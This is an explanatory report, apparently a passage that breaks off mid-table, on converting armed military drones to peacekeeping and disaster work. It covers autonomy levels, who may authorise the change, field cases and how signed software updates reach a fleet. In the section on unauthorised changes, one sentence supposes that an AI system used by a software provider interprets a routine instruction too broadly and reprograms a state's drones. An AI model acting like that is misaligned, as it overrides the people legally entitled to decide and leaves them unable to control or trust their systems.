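# Reprogramming autonomous military and security drones for peacekeeping and aid: who controls and authorises the change

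## What does it mean to turn an armed drone over to peacekeeping or aid work?

A drone is an aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Armed forces, border guards and police use drones to watch people and places, and some military models also carry missiles or bombs. Turning such an aircraft over to peacekeeping or aid means giving it a different job, such as watching a ceasefire line for a United Nations mission or mapping roads after an earthquake so relief trucks can get through. A converted drone is one that a state or security service built or bought for military or security use and later assigned to such a task.

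What a modern drone does depends on both its equipment and its software, which runs on the aircraft, at the operator's desk and on computers that may belong to a private company. Changing the equipment means bringing the aircraft into a hangar, but people can change the software remotely. Most of the hard questions about conversion arise because the people able to change the software are not always the people with the legal power to decide what the drone is for.

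### The parts of a drone system

Engineers usually speak of an unmanned aircraft system, because the aircraft can do little alone. Penn State's *Lesson 2*, part of a university course on the subject, lists the vehicle, its payload, the control elements, the data link and the people, and adds a weapon system for military versions. A slightly finer division helps in thinking about conversion:

- The airframe is the body, wings and engine.
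- The sensors are the cameras, infrared imagers and radar.
- The payload is whatever the airframe carries to do its job. Engineers often count the sensors as payload. Missiles are payload too, and so is a box of medicine.
- The onboard computer runs the autopilot and any program that recognises objects in the camera picture.
- The data link is the radio or satellite connection that takes commands to the aircraft and brings pictures back.
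- The control station is where the crew sits, with its maps, displays and flight controls.
- The servers store mission plans, recorded video and the software itself, and they send new versions of that software to the aircraft and stations.

The parts of an armed drone system can be very far apart. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper*, an official fact sheet on an American armed drone, describes a complete system as the aircraft plus a ground control station, a satellite link, spare equipment and crews. The quoted price of $56.5 million, in 2011 dollars, covers four aircraft with their sensors, a station and a link. A launch team near the runway handles take-off and landing, and a pilot and a sensor operator in the United States fly the rest of the mission by satellite. The Reaper can carry up to eight Hellfire missiles, but the Air Force lists its main job as collecting intelligence, with strikes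 second. It therefore already does much of what a ceasefire monitor or a relief agency would want from it.

A drone network consists of drones and the stations, links, servers and update channels that direct them. A change at a server can reach every drone connected to it, whereas a mechanic working on one airframe changes only that drone. Control stations can also be changed. Novelly (2026), in *General Atomics plans upgrade so ground stations can fly newer MQ-9 drones*, reported that the Reaper's manufacturer will sell a package that lets operators fly the newer MQ-9B from their existing terminals.

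### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person flies the aircraft from somewhere else. With automation, the machine carries out steps that somebody fixed beforehand. For example, the autopilot in Penn State's *The Command and Control Element* flies a mission from preprogrammed instructions without the operator stepping in. With autonomy, a person sets the goal and the machine chooses the steps to reach it, for instance by taking a new path around a storm.

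Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, accept the International Committee of the Red Cross's view that no clear technical distinction separates automation from autonomy, and they propose a sliding scale. They also argue, more usefully for conversion, that autonomy belongs to particular functions and not to a whole machine. Military planners divide an attack into finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing to strike it, engaging it and assessing the result. A drone might track a lorry without human help but be unable to fire until a person presses a button. So an autonomous drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

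That definition follows the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main US policy on the subject. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. In a 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the 2023 wording may change.

People can control an attack in three usual ways, which writers on the subject describe by the human's place in a "loop" of decisions:

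- A person approves each attack ("in the loop"). The weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The Pentagon calls this semi-autonomous.
- A person supervises and can veto ("on the loop"). The weapon selects and engages by itself while an operator watches, ready to stop it. The Pentagon's term is operator-supervised.
- A person sets limits in advance ("out of the loop"). Before launch somebody fixes the area, the time and the type of target, and the weapon does the rest. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radar transmitters in roughly this way.

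The same aircraft can move between these categories without any change to its body. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final call on each target. Outsiders can struggle to tell which arrangement was in force. After a 2021 UN report on the use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.

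Some specialists would drop the loop vocabulary. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks argues that it falsely implies that a human is watching continuously. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the vocabulary helpful for simple, linear systems but outdated for complex ones. Conversion adds another difficulty because the labels describe who acts at the moment of attack and leave out whoever wrote, trained or updated the software beforehand. An operator may approve every strike but have no part in deciding what the system will display as a possible target.

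### Payload, software or orders

A state can convert an armed drone by changing its payload. Ground crews remove the missiles and fit a better camera, a radio relay or a cargo pod. The US Air Force already equips the Reaper with "mission kits", which combine different weapons and sensors for different tasks. Crews have to convert each aircraft separately, and an inspector can check the result by looking under the wing. They would have to bring the missiles back to rearm the drone.

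A software conversion leaves the hardware unchanged. Programmers might block the command that releases a weapon, or replace a model trained to recognise military vehicles with one trained to recognise people stranded on roofs. One update can alter a whole fleet without changing how the drones look, and another can undo it. The US military directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data. One stated reason is to correct unintended behaviour in time, but the same capability also makes a conversion easy to reverse.

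Commanders can also leave the hardware and software as they are and change only the orders. A drone that searched for fighters yesterday might look for a gap in a flood barrier today. This is the easiest conversion but also the least durable, since a single radio call can reverse it. Lundgren and Wood use a very similar case to argue against defining a weapon by the purpose of its deployment. They argue that missile-armed autonomous drones sent out only to observe are still autonomous weapon systems, partly because their overseers can switch them to strike mode in mid-flight. The argument is persuasive from the perspective of people on the ground, who have little reason to trust an armed aircraft because of orders they cannot see.

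In practice the three will often go together. Removing the missiles without changing the software may leave a drone that still marks people as targets on the operator's screen, and a software block on firing leaves live missiles on the drone.

### An invented fleet

To see who decides, suppose a state owns 200 armed surveillance drones. Each carries a camera, a radar and two missiles, and its crew must approve every attack. A private company, the software provider, writes the programs and runs the servers that send out updates. It also holds the signing key, a secret number used to mark an update as genuine so that a drone will accept it. The fleet can move to peacekeeping or aid work in three ways.

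### The owning state orders the change

After a major flood, the defence minister orders all 200 drones to search for survivors. Ground crews remove the missiles, commanders issue new flight plans, and the provider, at the ministry's request, sends out a model that recognises people in water. The minister makes the decision, within any limits set by the state's law, and the crews and the provider carry it out. If the provider declines to help, the ministry can still remove the missiles and change the orders, but it will have to use the old recognition software.

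Military drones have been used this way before. In 2013 a California Air National Guard unit flew Predator drones, an older type than the Reaper, to give firefighters a live picture of the Rim fire near Yosemite. Approval took three days. The Secretary of Defense was abroad and hard to reach, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civil airspace, had never handled such a request. *163rd Attack Wing converts Reapers into hunter-killers of wildfire* (Solman, 2017) reports that approval was much faster in October 2017. The Secretary of Defense approved the use of Reapers in 30 minutes, the FAA followed within three hours, and the first aircraft took off an hour later. Two Reapers, swapping every 12 hours, mapped the edges of six fires. The federal disaster agency then asked for the locations of burnt and surviving buildings, and the crews added that task in flight. *California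 Air Guard Showcases MQ-9's Role in Disaster Response* (Derfelt) reports that the unit has continued this work, including at the Palisades and Eaton fires. Even inside the United States, the military needed the FAA's permission as well as the Secretary of Defense's.

Flights abroad also involve another government's consent. CENTCOM's *US Drone Observes Aid Truck Looted by Hamas in Gaza* (2025), a release from the US military command for the Middle East, reports that on 31 October 2025 a Reaper monitoring the Gaza ceasefire filmed suspected Hamas operatives taking an aid truck from its driver. The Jerusalem Post, citing a New York Times report, said the American flights had Israel's consent. CENTCOM did not mention whether the aircraft was armed. The California and Gaza flights both seem to have involved new orders rather than reprogramming, since none of these accounts mentions new software.

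### The state lends or gives the drones away

Suppose the state offers its fleet to a UN peacekeeping mission. If it sends its own crews, it keeps control of the drones. The mission requests flights and receives the pictures, but the state can refuse a task or recall the aircraft. If the state gives the drones and their control stations away outright, the mission decides where they fly. The mission then depends on the company, as the state did, because the company still holds the signing key.

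Both arrangements have been used in practice, though not with armed fleets. In Mali, the German military and a contractor, Airbus Defence and Space, jointly ran three Israeli-made Heron 1 reconnaissance drones for the UN mission and passed the results to its analysis centre, according to Shephard Media's *Heron 1 completes one year in Mali*. Germany still made the main decisions. Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr Heron 1 to continue Mali operations* reports that only German military personnel operated the aircraft, and that the German parliament's budget committee had to approve about €30 million for one more year. In the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2013, by contrast, a drone flew for the first time under the direct control of a UN mission rather than a contributing state, according to Dorn and Webb (2017) in *Eyes in the Sky for Peacekeeping*. That case is an example of UN control but not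 clearly of conversion, because the UN hired the drones by contract.

Lending a drone can require several permissions. In 2014, Germany offered two unarmed military drones to help the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe watch the ceasefire in eastern Ukraine. The German soldiers operating them would have needed armed protection. AP's *Germany, France offer drones for eastern Ukraine* (2014) noted that the mission's mandate did not allow such protection, and Ukraine's foreign minister also raised the matter of parliamentary approval.

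Few states can lend drones. *Satisfying ISR Requirements in Stabilization Missions*, from JAPCC, a NATO-linked centre for the study of air power, counted only 11 NATO members that owned or were buying long-endurance drones of the relevant class. Most countries that send large contingents to UN missions had none, so planners turn to contractors.

### Somebody changes the drones without the state's order

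One morning the crews of the invented fleet find that their missiles will not fire and that new flight plans are sending all 200 aircraft to follow aid convoys. An engineer at the provider may have signed the update out of conviction, an intruder may have stolen the signing key, or an AI system that the provider uses to write and send updates may have interpreted a routine instruction much too broadly. In each case, nobody with the legal power to order the change had done so. The convoys may be safer, but the state has lost control of its fleet, and at first it cannot know who took control or whether the next update will be as harmless.

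No software provider is known to have converted a state's armed drones to peacekeeping or aid without that state's order, and none of the cases above involves an intruder or an AI system. A government might well keep such a change secret, so the lack of known cases is only modest evidence that it could not happen. The Pentagon's directive addresses the broader danger by requiring designers to build in anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that could follow from "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

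The nearest recorded event was an open dispute about what a customer may do with a product, and it did not change any drone's task. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disagreed over the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons.

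## What have drones done in peacekeeping and aid, and what could converted military drones add?

Peacekeepers and relief workers have flown drones for about 20 years, and nearly all of those aircraft were unarmed from the start. Their experience is a fair guide to how drones can support a ceasefire or relief effort, but a weaker one to what converted armed drones would add, because few of the flights used them.

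### Watching a ceasefire line

The most thorough trial took place in eastern Ukraine. In March 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sent unarmed civilians to observe the conflict between Ukrainian forces and Russian-backed separatists and, later, to help oversee the Minsk peace agreements. The mission flew its first drone that October. It had turned down an early offer of military drones and chosen commercial ones under its own civilian control, as Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka recount in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (2020). By 2019 it was using three sizes:

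| Drone | Range | Who flew it | Share of banned weapons found, July–September 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range (Schiebel Camcopter S-100) | 160 km | Contractor's pilots | 44% |
| Mid-range (mostly Delair-Tech DT18) | 15–30 km | Trained monitors | 0.4% |
| Mini (DJI Phantom and Inspire) | 3–5 km | Trained monitors | 14% |

The last column counts weapons that either side kept in places it had agreed to clear. Drones found more than half of them, patrols another 34%, and satellite or other aerial images 7%. The mid-range planes contributed almost nothing. The Global Observatory reported that they needed soft ground to land on, which made them unsuitable where there were mines or unexploded shells.

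The Camcopter, a small uncrewed helicopter, was the only model with an infrared camera. This mattered because about 60% of the ceasefire violations on record took place at night, when patrols could not safely go out. Even this civilian mission depended on a contractor to fly and maintain its best drones, while mission staff planned the routes and controlled the camera. In 2018 a long-range drone filmed trucks, one carrying an armoured personnel carrier, entering and leaving Ukraine on an unpaved road near the Russian border, where there was no official crossing.

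The warring sides shot at the mission's drones or jammed them almost twice a week. In early February 2015, FlightGlobal reported, one Camcopter came back with a hole in its rotor blade and the mission lost contact with another the next day, leaving two of its four aircraft available. Attacks and slow contract talks later stopped long-range flights for more than 18 months, until March 2018. In October 2018, according to the OSCE (2018), another long-range drone disappeared at night while following seven trucks near the Russian border. The long-range drones had taken almost 17% of the mission's budget in 2016, although the contractor bore the cost of any losses.

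Jamming was still a serious problem in 2021. OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021) describes interference with the GPS signals that drones use to find their position on 62.5% of long-range flights over two months. On 6 April, interference prevented a take-off for the first time since the flights began. The mission could determine only that the source was within tens of kilometres. In June, the OSCE (2021) lost a drone that encountered the same interference while trying to land at its base in government-held territory.

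The mission was much better at finding violations than at stopping them. Its mandate barred it from saying who had broken the ceasefire, even when its own pictures made the answer fairly obvious. Verjee (2022), in *Ceasefire monitoring under fire*, lists this as a limit of a mission that had once looked like a model for others. Verjee argues in a later study, based on 52 interviews and written exchanges with former monitors, that the technology could also encourage violations. Shooting at a camera has fewer consequences for a fighter than attacking a patrol, and some fighters wanted to test how much the monitors could see. The interviews are good evidence that this happened, but they cannot establish whether the drones prevented more violations than they provoked.

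### What a ceasefire agreement has to settle

Drones are now among the things a ceasefire must control. When a three-day truce between Russia and Ukraine expired in May 2026, monitoring channels on both sides reported combat drone launches soon after midnight, according to UNN's *The ceasefire between Ukraine and the Russian Federation has ended*. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, examined how technology could help monitors in *Exploring the use of technology for remote ceasefire monitoring and verification* (2022). Its November 2026 report, Khotcholava's *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements*, identifies the challenges drones pose to ceasefires and offers practical options for mediators, negotiators and monitoring bodies.

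Two other 2026 papers, both from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, examine such problems on particular front lines. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, plans for a line of more than 1,000 km in Ukraine with a buffer zone 15 km wide. Cheap drones are so common there that either army, or a rogue group, could attack and deny it, or stage an attack and blame the other side. Kemp therefore proposes that the agreement ban both armies' drones from the zone, or at least from flying below an agreed height such as 3,000 metres, but exempt those used by monitors. Both armies would also pull back the jammers and air defences that threaten the monitors' drones.

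The exemption works only if soldiers can tell a monitor's drone from an enemy's. Kemp suggests distinctive colours, flashing lights and radio transponders, along with a few radio channels reserved for the monitors. Listening posts along the edge of the zone would pick up any other transmission. Kemp also borrows another writer's proposal that each authorised drone send out a constantly changing digital signature, which both sides could check against a shared register. A valid signature would identify a converted drone, but it would not prove that the missiles were gone or that the firing software had changed.

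Kemp also wants any attack on monitoring equipment to count as a violation, with a joint body to follow up serious incidents. Monitors would probably have no mandate to shoot down intruding drones. They could jam some, but not those steered through a fibre-optic cable, so Kemp also recommends interceptors, nets and cages. These defences reflect how much drone warfare has changed since the OSCE's monitors left in 2022.

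South Korea is bringing in armed machines to help monitor the Korean demilitarised zone, which is about 240 km long and 4 km wide. Bosack (2026), in *Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems*, describes a South Korean plan with three stages. In the first, drones, ground robots and remotely controlled guns join the troops in the zone. In the second, most of the troops move to a control centre in the rear. In the third, the machines run by themselves unless something goes wrong. South Korea has already installed remotely controlled grenade launchers and heavy machine guns, and it is considering armed multi-rotor drones.

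Bosack, who used to help enforce the Korean armistice, has practical objections. North Korean soldiers do manual work in the zone, and an axe can look like a rifle on a thermal camera. People also defect across the line, and a system has to recognise them. A drone that loses its radio link may cross the border by accident. The two Koreas have never discussed monitoring the zone with drones, and the 1953 armistice doesn't provide for them, so the North could treat each new machine as a violation and bring in its own. Bosack would write any such system into the agreement before anyone deploys it, and would keep a person in control of every machine that can use force.

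### Warning of attacks on civilians

The UN first used unarmed drones in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2006, when Belgian troops serving with its mission there brought four for surveillance. *Peacekeepers in the Sky* (Puig Larrauri and Meier, 2015) reports that one was shot down and another crashed after a mechanical failure, killing one person and injuring several. The deployment did not last long. Drones returned to Congo in 2013, this time under the UN's direct control. The UN mission in Mali used drones alongside radar and tethered balloons, and listened to radio broadcasts for hate speech, according to *100 Voices on Technology & Peace Operations* by ZIF, a German centre for peace operations.

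In a UN peacekeeping mission, the military commander reports to a civilian head. Puig Larrauri and Meier conclude that the mission's drones belong to the civilian head and are not military assets. This distinction is sound in principle but means little to people on the ground who see the drones overhead.

Responding to what a drone sees is the harder problem. A camera can pick out armed men walking towards a village at night, but the villagers are safer only if troops get there first or somebody tells them to leave. The Congo mission could at least pass warnings to a brigade that had orders to contain militants by force. A mission that only watches a border has no such unit. Kemp similarly argues that better sensors only speed up reports of ceasefire violations unless there is some way to hold violators to account. A longer-range drone from a military fleet would let a mission watch a wider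 area, but it might well produce more warnings than the mission has troops to answer.

### Mapping disasters

The clearest cases of conversion come from disaster work. After hurricanes Harvey and Irma struck Texas and Florida in 2017, the US Air National Guard surveyed the damage with drones that the FAA, quoted in Franke's *A Drone’s Strike Away*, described as "normally tasked for combat operations". The Guard used the pictures to decide which areas most needed help. US Customs and Border Protection sent drones from Texas to Florida, where they mapped power plants and other infrastructure by radar for the federal disaster agency. Franke mentions no new software for these flights or for the Guard's flights over the California fires that October.

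The FAA issued more than 130 airspace permits for the 2017 storms, many of them to other operators. Nobody coordinated the flights after an earlier disaster, Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in November 2013. Several relief groups flew drones to look for blocked roads and displaced people. Patrick Meier, who was in Manila with the UN at the time, said the teams did not share their pictures with local authorities or other relief groups, and that many did not know the others were flying. Adding more drones, whether converted military ones or not, would have made the confusion worse.

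### Carrying supplies and wounded people

Small civilian drones already deliver medical goods. Franke mentions the company Zipline, which flies blood and medicine in Rwanda. Its aircraft need no conversion and carry light loads.

Military designs might help with heavier loads. In 2017 the US Marine Corps showed a prototype of a disposable glider that drops from a cargo plane, carries up to 700 pounds (about 320 kg) for 80 miles and lands within 150 feet of its target. Each would cost an estimated $1,500 to $3,000. A Marine officer suggested disaster relief as one of its possible uses. When a hurricane wrecked Puerto Rico's ports, airports and roads later that year, drones were largely absent from the early relief effort.

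Evacuation by air is newer still. In October 2026, Newdick (2026) reported in *Aerial Drones Appear To Be Picking Up Wounded Off The Battlefield* that a heavy-lift hexacopter, a drone with six rotors, had been shown lifting a wounded Ukrainian soldier out of an area full of enemy drones, which he said "would be a world first". The army was rescuing one of its own, so this was not yet humanitarian work, but it suggests that a drone can carry a person out of a place where a helicopter or ambulance crew would probably be killed. One successful lift is little evidence of how often the method works, and nobody can treat a patient who is hanging under a drone.

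### Why aid organisations distrust military drones

Aid workers in war zones depend on armed groups letting them through. They get permission by being neutral and talking to whoever controls the road, and drones have made both harder. Drone incidents affecting humanitarian operations rose by 150% in 2025 and contributed to the deaths of at least 159 aid workers, according to *Drones are breaking the deal that once kept aid workers safe*, an October 2026 Lowy Institute article by the head of a forum on aid security. Attacks of all kinds have killed more than 1,000 aid workers in the past three years.

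When gunmen fire on an aid convoy, the agency can usually ask their commander what went wrong. After a drone strike, it may not know whom to ask. According to the article, several forces fly the same large models, such as the Chinese Wing Loong and the Turkish Bayraktar, so recognising the aircraft does not identify the attacker. If an aid agency borrowed a converted Bayraktar, people on the ground would find it even harder to tell who was flying it, because it would look like the aircraft that had bombed them.

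Fear of this kind builds up over years. Kemp writes that drones have terrorised people in Ukraine for almost a decade, and wants human monitors on the ground partly to reassure them. Puig Larrauri and Meier found that in some places the word "drone" immediately brings the armed Predator to mind. White paint or a lit symbol may help with soldiers who know the rules. Whether a converted drone may carry a protective emblem such as the red cross is a legal question.

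Aid organisations also worry about who might use the images drones collect. An image of a damaged road can help an artillery officer as well as a relief convoy. In Ukraine, the OSCE's monitors worried that the warring sides were secretly watching their video, and Verjee found that monitoring technology could inadvertently improve those sides' military abilities. Puig Larrauri and Meier add that a mission's promise to protect the people in its images may not last after the mission ends. They also warn that a relief agency that accepts surveillance from a peacekeeping mission may look like part of that mission, which may not be neutral. Even with its missiles removed, a converted drone strengthens that suspicion if its video still passes through servers belonging to an army or its software provider.

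### Where conversion would help

The first argument for converting military drones is their range. The Camcopter could reach 160 km. By Franke's figures, the Reaper can fly for up to 27 hours and cover more than 3,600 miles (about 5,900 km), which is enough to watch a long front and the areas far behind it where armies are supposed to keep their heavy weapons. It also carries up to 3,850 pounds (about 1,750 kg), compared with the 150 to 300 kg that Kemp gives for long-range drones in general. But a Reaper carries its load under its wings and needs a runway, so it cannot land in a village square to deliver food or pick up a patient.

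Converted military drones may resist jamming better than commercial ones, but no mission has flown both kinds together in the same conditions. Armies expect enemies to jam their drones, so they have reason to pay for protection, whereas the OSCE's commercial drones met interference on most of their long-range flights. The strongest example of resistance is the fibre-optic drone, because radio jammers cannot break a control and video link that runs through a cable, though the cable does not protect a GPS receiver.

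Armies already own many drones. The Pentagon had nearly 7,500 by 2010, and Kemp notes that Russia and Ukraine both have plenty of equipment that could monitor a ceasefire. Existing drones still need crews, spare parts and software support, and large ones crash. Franke cites a Washington Post count of more than 400 military drones involved in accidents between 2001 and 2014. About half of those accidents destroyed the aircraft or did at least $2 million of damage. A relief agency that accepted a donated drone of this kind would be taking on a considerable risk to the people beneath it.

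Bosack advises against converting military equipment for use in demilitarised zones. He would buy equipment made for monitoring peace "rather than repurposing existing military platforms", because battlefield systems are built to find and destroy targets, while monitoring requires restraint and openness about what the system is doing. He also says that no commercial product suits such zones, and he accepts that military equipment could be modified. So his objection applies most strongly to a quick conversion in which the army changes the orders and little else.

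Converted military drones are best suited to mapping after a disaster. Mapping needs range and a good camera, military crews have already done it, and a government working inside its own borders does not have to persuade an enemy to trust the aircraft. The next best use is ceasefire monitoring, mainly in areas well behind the front, provided that both sides agree and a third party controls the flights and the pictures. Warning civilians of attacks needs much the same aircraft, but missions are usually short of troops who can respond. Converting armed drones for small deliveries makes little sense because civilian drones already make them. Military cargo drones are better suited to carrying heavy supplies and perhaps, after far more testing, the wounded.

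## How is a drone's purpose changed in software, and how can the change fail?

A drone's job depends on several layers of software. Moving it from attack to monitoring or delivery means changing only some of these layers, and some changes are much harder than others. An operator can alter a setting, such as maximum height, in minutes. New code takes longer because programmers have to write and test it. Retraining a model requires new pictures labelled by people, because engineers train it by adjusting a huge number of internal values until its answers match the labels.

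For an armed surveillance drone, the work would look roughly like this:

| Layer | What it does | Change for monitoring | Change for delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | Keeps the aircraft stable | Settings for the new weight | Settings, and new code for unusual loads |
| Navigation | Finds the position and follows a route | Settings: new routes and maps | New code for landing at unprepared sites |
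| Recognition of objects | Labels what the camera sees | Often the old model, retrained for local conditions | Retrained model for people and clear ground |
| Mission planning | Turns an order into steps | New code, or retraining if the planner is a trained model | The same |
| Permitted areas and actions | Blocks flights and actions outside set limits | Settings | Settings |
| Weapon release | Passes the firing command to the weapon | A setting to block it, or new code to remove it | The same, plus code for releasing cargo |

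### What each layer needs

The autopilot needs correct figures for the aircraft's weight and balance, so even removing the missiles affects flight control. The YFQ-42A, a prototype American combat drone, crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. The manufacturer's statement, *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026), attributes the crash to the autopilot miscalculating the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The statement does not mention a change of payload, but converting a drone changes both figures.

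Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the YFQ-42's new autopilot had flown only about 43 times. General Atomics' standard autopilot has flown nearly 700,000 sorties. A conversion that keeps an old autopilot, and stays within weights it has already carried, is therefore much safer than one that needs new flight-control code. Armed drones already cope with the sudden loss of weight when they fire a missile, but a load swinging on a cable is a new problem.

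To send a drone along a ceasefire line, the crew mainly has to load new routes and maps. Delivery to a village is harder because the software has to find a clear spot and steer around wires and trees. It also needs accurate, current data. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), a review of small-drone security, describes how drone traffic systems draw on outside databases of terrain, obstacles and weather. Corrupted or outdated data can pass straight into route planning and no-fly boundaries. After a flood, for example, last month's map may show bridges that are no longer there.

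Monitoring and aid differ most in what the drone must recognise. Ceasefire monitoring involves looking for tanks and guns, which a military recognition model already labels. A model with no category for flood survivors cannot find them, whatever settings an operator chooses. Engineers have to collect pictures of people in water and on roofs, taken from the drones' flying height, and mark every person in them. They then train the model further on most of the pictures and test it on the rest.

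A mission planner built for attack might search, track, close in and strike, whereas one built for monitoring should keep its distance and keep filming. If a planner follows written rules, programmers can rewrite them, but some newer planners are trained models. TechSpot describes a test in California in which Scout AI used a model with more than 100 billion adjustable values to plan a mission and pass parts of it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones. One drone then destroyed an unarmed truck. Scout AI had retrained general-purpose models to do this. Programmers converting such a system may find no attack routine to delete, because its behaviour comes from those values. They could retrain it, but Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

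Limits on areas and actions are usually the easiest to change. An operator or an intruder can redraw a boundary on a map. Blocking or unblocking weapon release can be equally quick. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) recommends keeping a drone's critical information in secure storage and checking it for alterations before the drone uses it.

### One software package, several jobs

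Companies already sell autonomy packages, software that flies an aircraft and carries out parts of its mission, for many types of aircraft. One example is MATRIX, from the helicopter maker Sikorsky. A press release from Sikorsky's parent company Lockheed Martin, *Sikorsky To Integrate MATRIX™ Autonomy Into BETA Technologies’ MV250* (2026), lists more than 20 types, "from helicopters and drones to fighters and cargo aircraft". Operators command all of them through the same interface, and the more than 100 people trained so far include firefighters as well as military staff.

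Sikorsky flew MATRIX on a BETA Technologies test aircraft in July 2026, within two weeks of the companies' formal agreement. MATRIX will next go into BETA's MV250, an uncrewed aircraft for carrying supplies. Airforce Technology describes the MV250 as designed for strike and surveillance as well as logistics, humanitarian assistance and disaster response.

Hivemind, a package from the American company Shield AI, has covered an even wider range of work. In June 2025 it flew a combat drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, to a simulated air-to-air kill, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026). That August, Shield AI (2025) announced that Hivemind had flown a helicopter for a Marine Corps supply programme after less than two months of integration work. Combining the technology of all four companies involved took longer. L3Harris' *Autonomous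 Logistics is the Marine Corps' Next Combat Advantage* (2026) reports that the fourth autonomous flight was the first to do so.

One aircraft can also carry rival software packages. In a flight announced in February 2026, Anduril's YFQ-44A, another combat drone prototype, completed a set of tests under Hivemind, switched in the air to Anduril's own Lattice software, and repeated the tests. Both packages connect to the aircraft through a government-owned standard design. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) presents this design as a way to avoid dependence on one supplier.

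Most of these accounts come from the companies that sell the software, and they describe tests and demonstrations. They are good evidence that flight and navigation software can be moved quickly between aircraft and jobs, but much weaker evidence that software can recognise a stranded family from the air. None of them describes an armed drone in service being switched to aid work.

### How an update reaches the drone

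Suppose the ministry that owns the invented fleet of 200 armed drones wants them to search for flood survivors. The drones run version 7 of the provider's software, and the provider starts work on version 8, which it can send through the channel it normally uses for software fixes. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran et al., 2021), a document on updating small connected devices, points out that a mechanism for fixing security flaws can also change settings and add functions.

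Engineers combine the new code, settings and recognition model into one package. AI tools may write some of the code, and Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that US military guidance on this use of AI took effect on 8 September 2026. The engineers test the package first on a simulated drone, then on real drone electronics that receive simulated signals, and finally in flight. Anduril and Shield AI used both kinds of simulation before the YFQ-44A flew with Hivemind.

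The provider attaches a manifest, a short machine-readable description of the update. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (Moran, Tschofenig and Birkholz) sets out the information a manifest must contain. The provider then uses its secret key to compute a signature from the package. Only the holder of that key can make the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing a single character of the package makes the signature invalid.

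Carmakers add another level of protection by using a root key to authorise the keys that sign software, according to *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security hardware in vehicles. A thief with a signing key could still send malicious software that a whole fleet would accept as genuine. A valid signature shows which key signed the package and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the package is safe or that the minister approved it.

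**Distribution and checking.** The provider's server sends version 8 to the control stations, and crews load it onto parked aircraft. PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, explains how a drone can check the new software. A small program called the bootloader runs first whenever the autopilot starts. It holds the public key and uses it to check the main software against the signature stored beside it. If they match, the main software starts. If someone has altered the software or signed it with the wrong key, the autopilot stays in the bootloader and the drone cannot fly.

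According to the manual, on some circuit boards the upload tool checks only part of the package, so it can report a successful upload even when the software will not start. A careful crew therefore restarts and test-flies a few drones before updating the rest.

If version 8 misbehaves, the crews will want to reinstall version 7, but a security measure may prevent this. The manifests in *Automotive HSMs* include a rollback counter, a number that rises with new releases. The device rejects any release with a lower number, so an attacker cannot reinstall an old version with a known flaw. This also stops the ministry from reinstalling version 7, unless the provider signs it again under a higher number or has built in an approved exception.

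Losing the key is worse because, according to PX4, nobody can then sign new software for the device, and recovery requires connecting a special tool to the hardware. ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot project, keeps a private key of its own so that a senior developer can rescue users in an emergency, as its *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* explains. This is helpful, but it means that a drone will also accept software from someone other than its owner.

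### When the scene is unlike the training pictures

Trained models often do badly on scenes that differ from their training data. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call this brittleness in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. Their example is a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also describe a less obvious case, in which developers train a model on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe. Each adjustment fits the model more closely to Europe, so it can perform poorly in the tropics even though its training included them.

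A flood could cause the same trouble for the 200 drones. Water reflects light, people lie down or wrap themselves in blankets, and a roof may look as warm as a body on an infrared image. The crew may not notice, because the model produces no alert for a survivor it misses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues draw on known weaknesses of AI. Their paper supports testing the drones where they will work, but they did not measure how well drones find people in a search.

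### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

A model that works exactly as tested can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alert. Suppose the drones detect 10,000 objects over a flooded town, and 20 of them are stranded people. The model finds 90% of the people and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any search for something rare:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
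|---|---|---|---|
| Stranded people | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other objects | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

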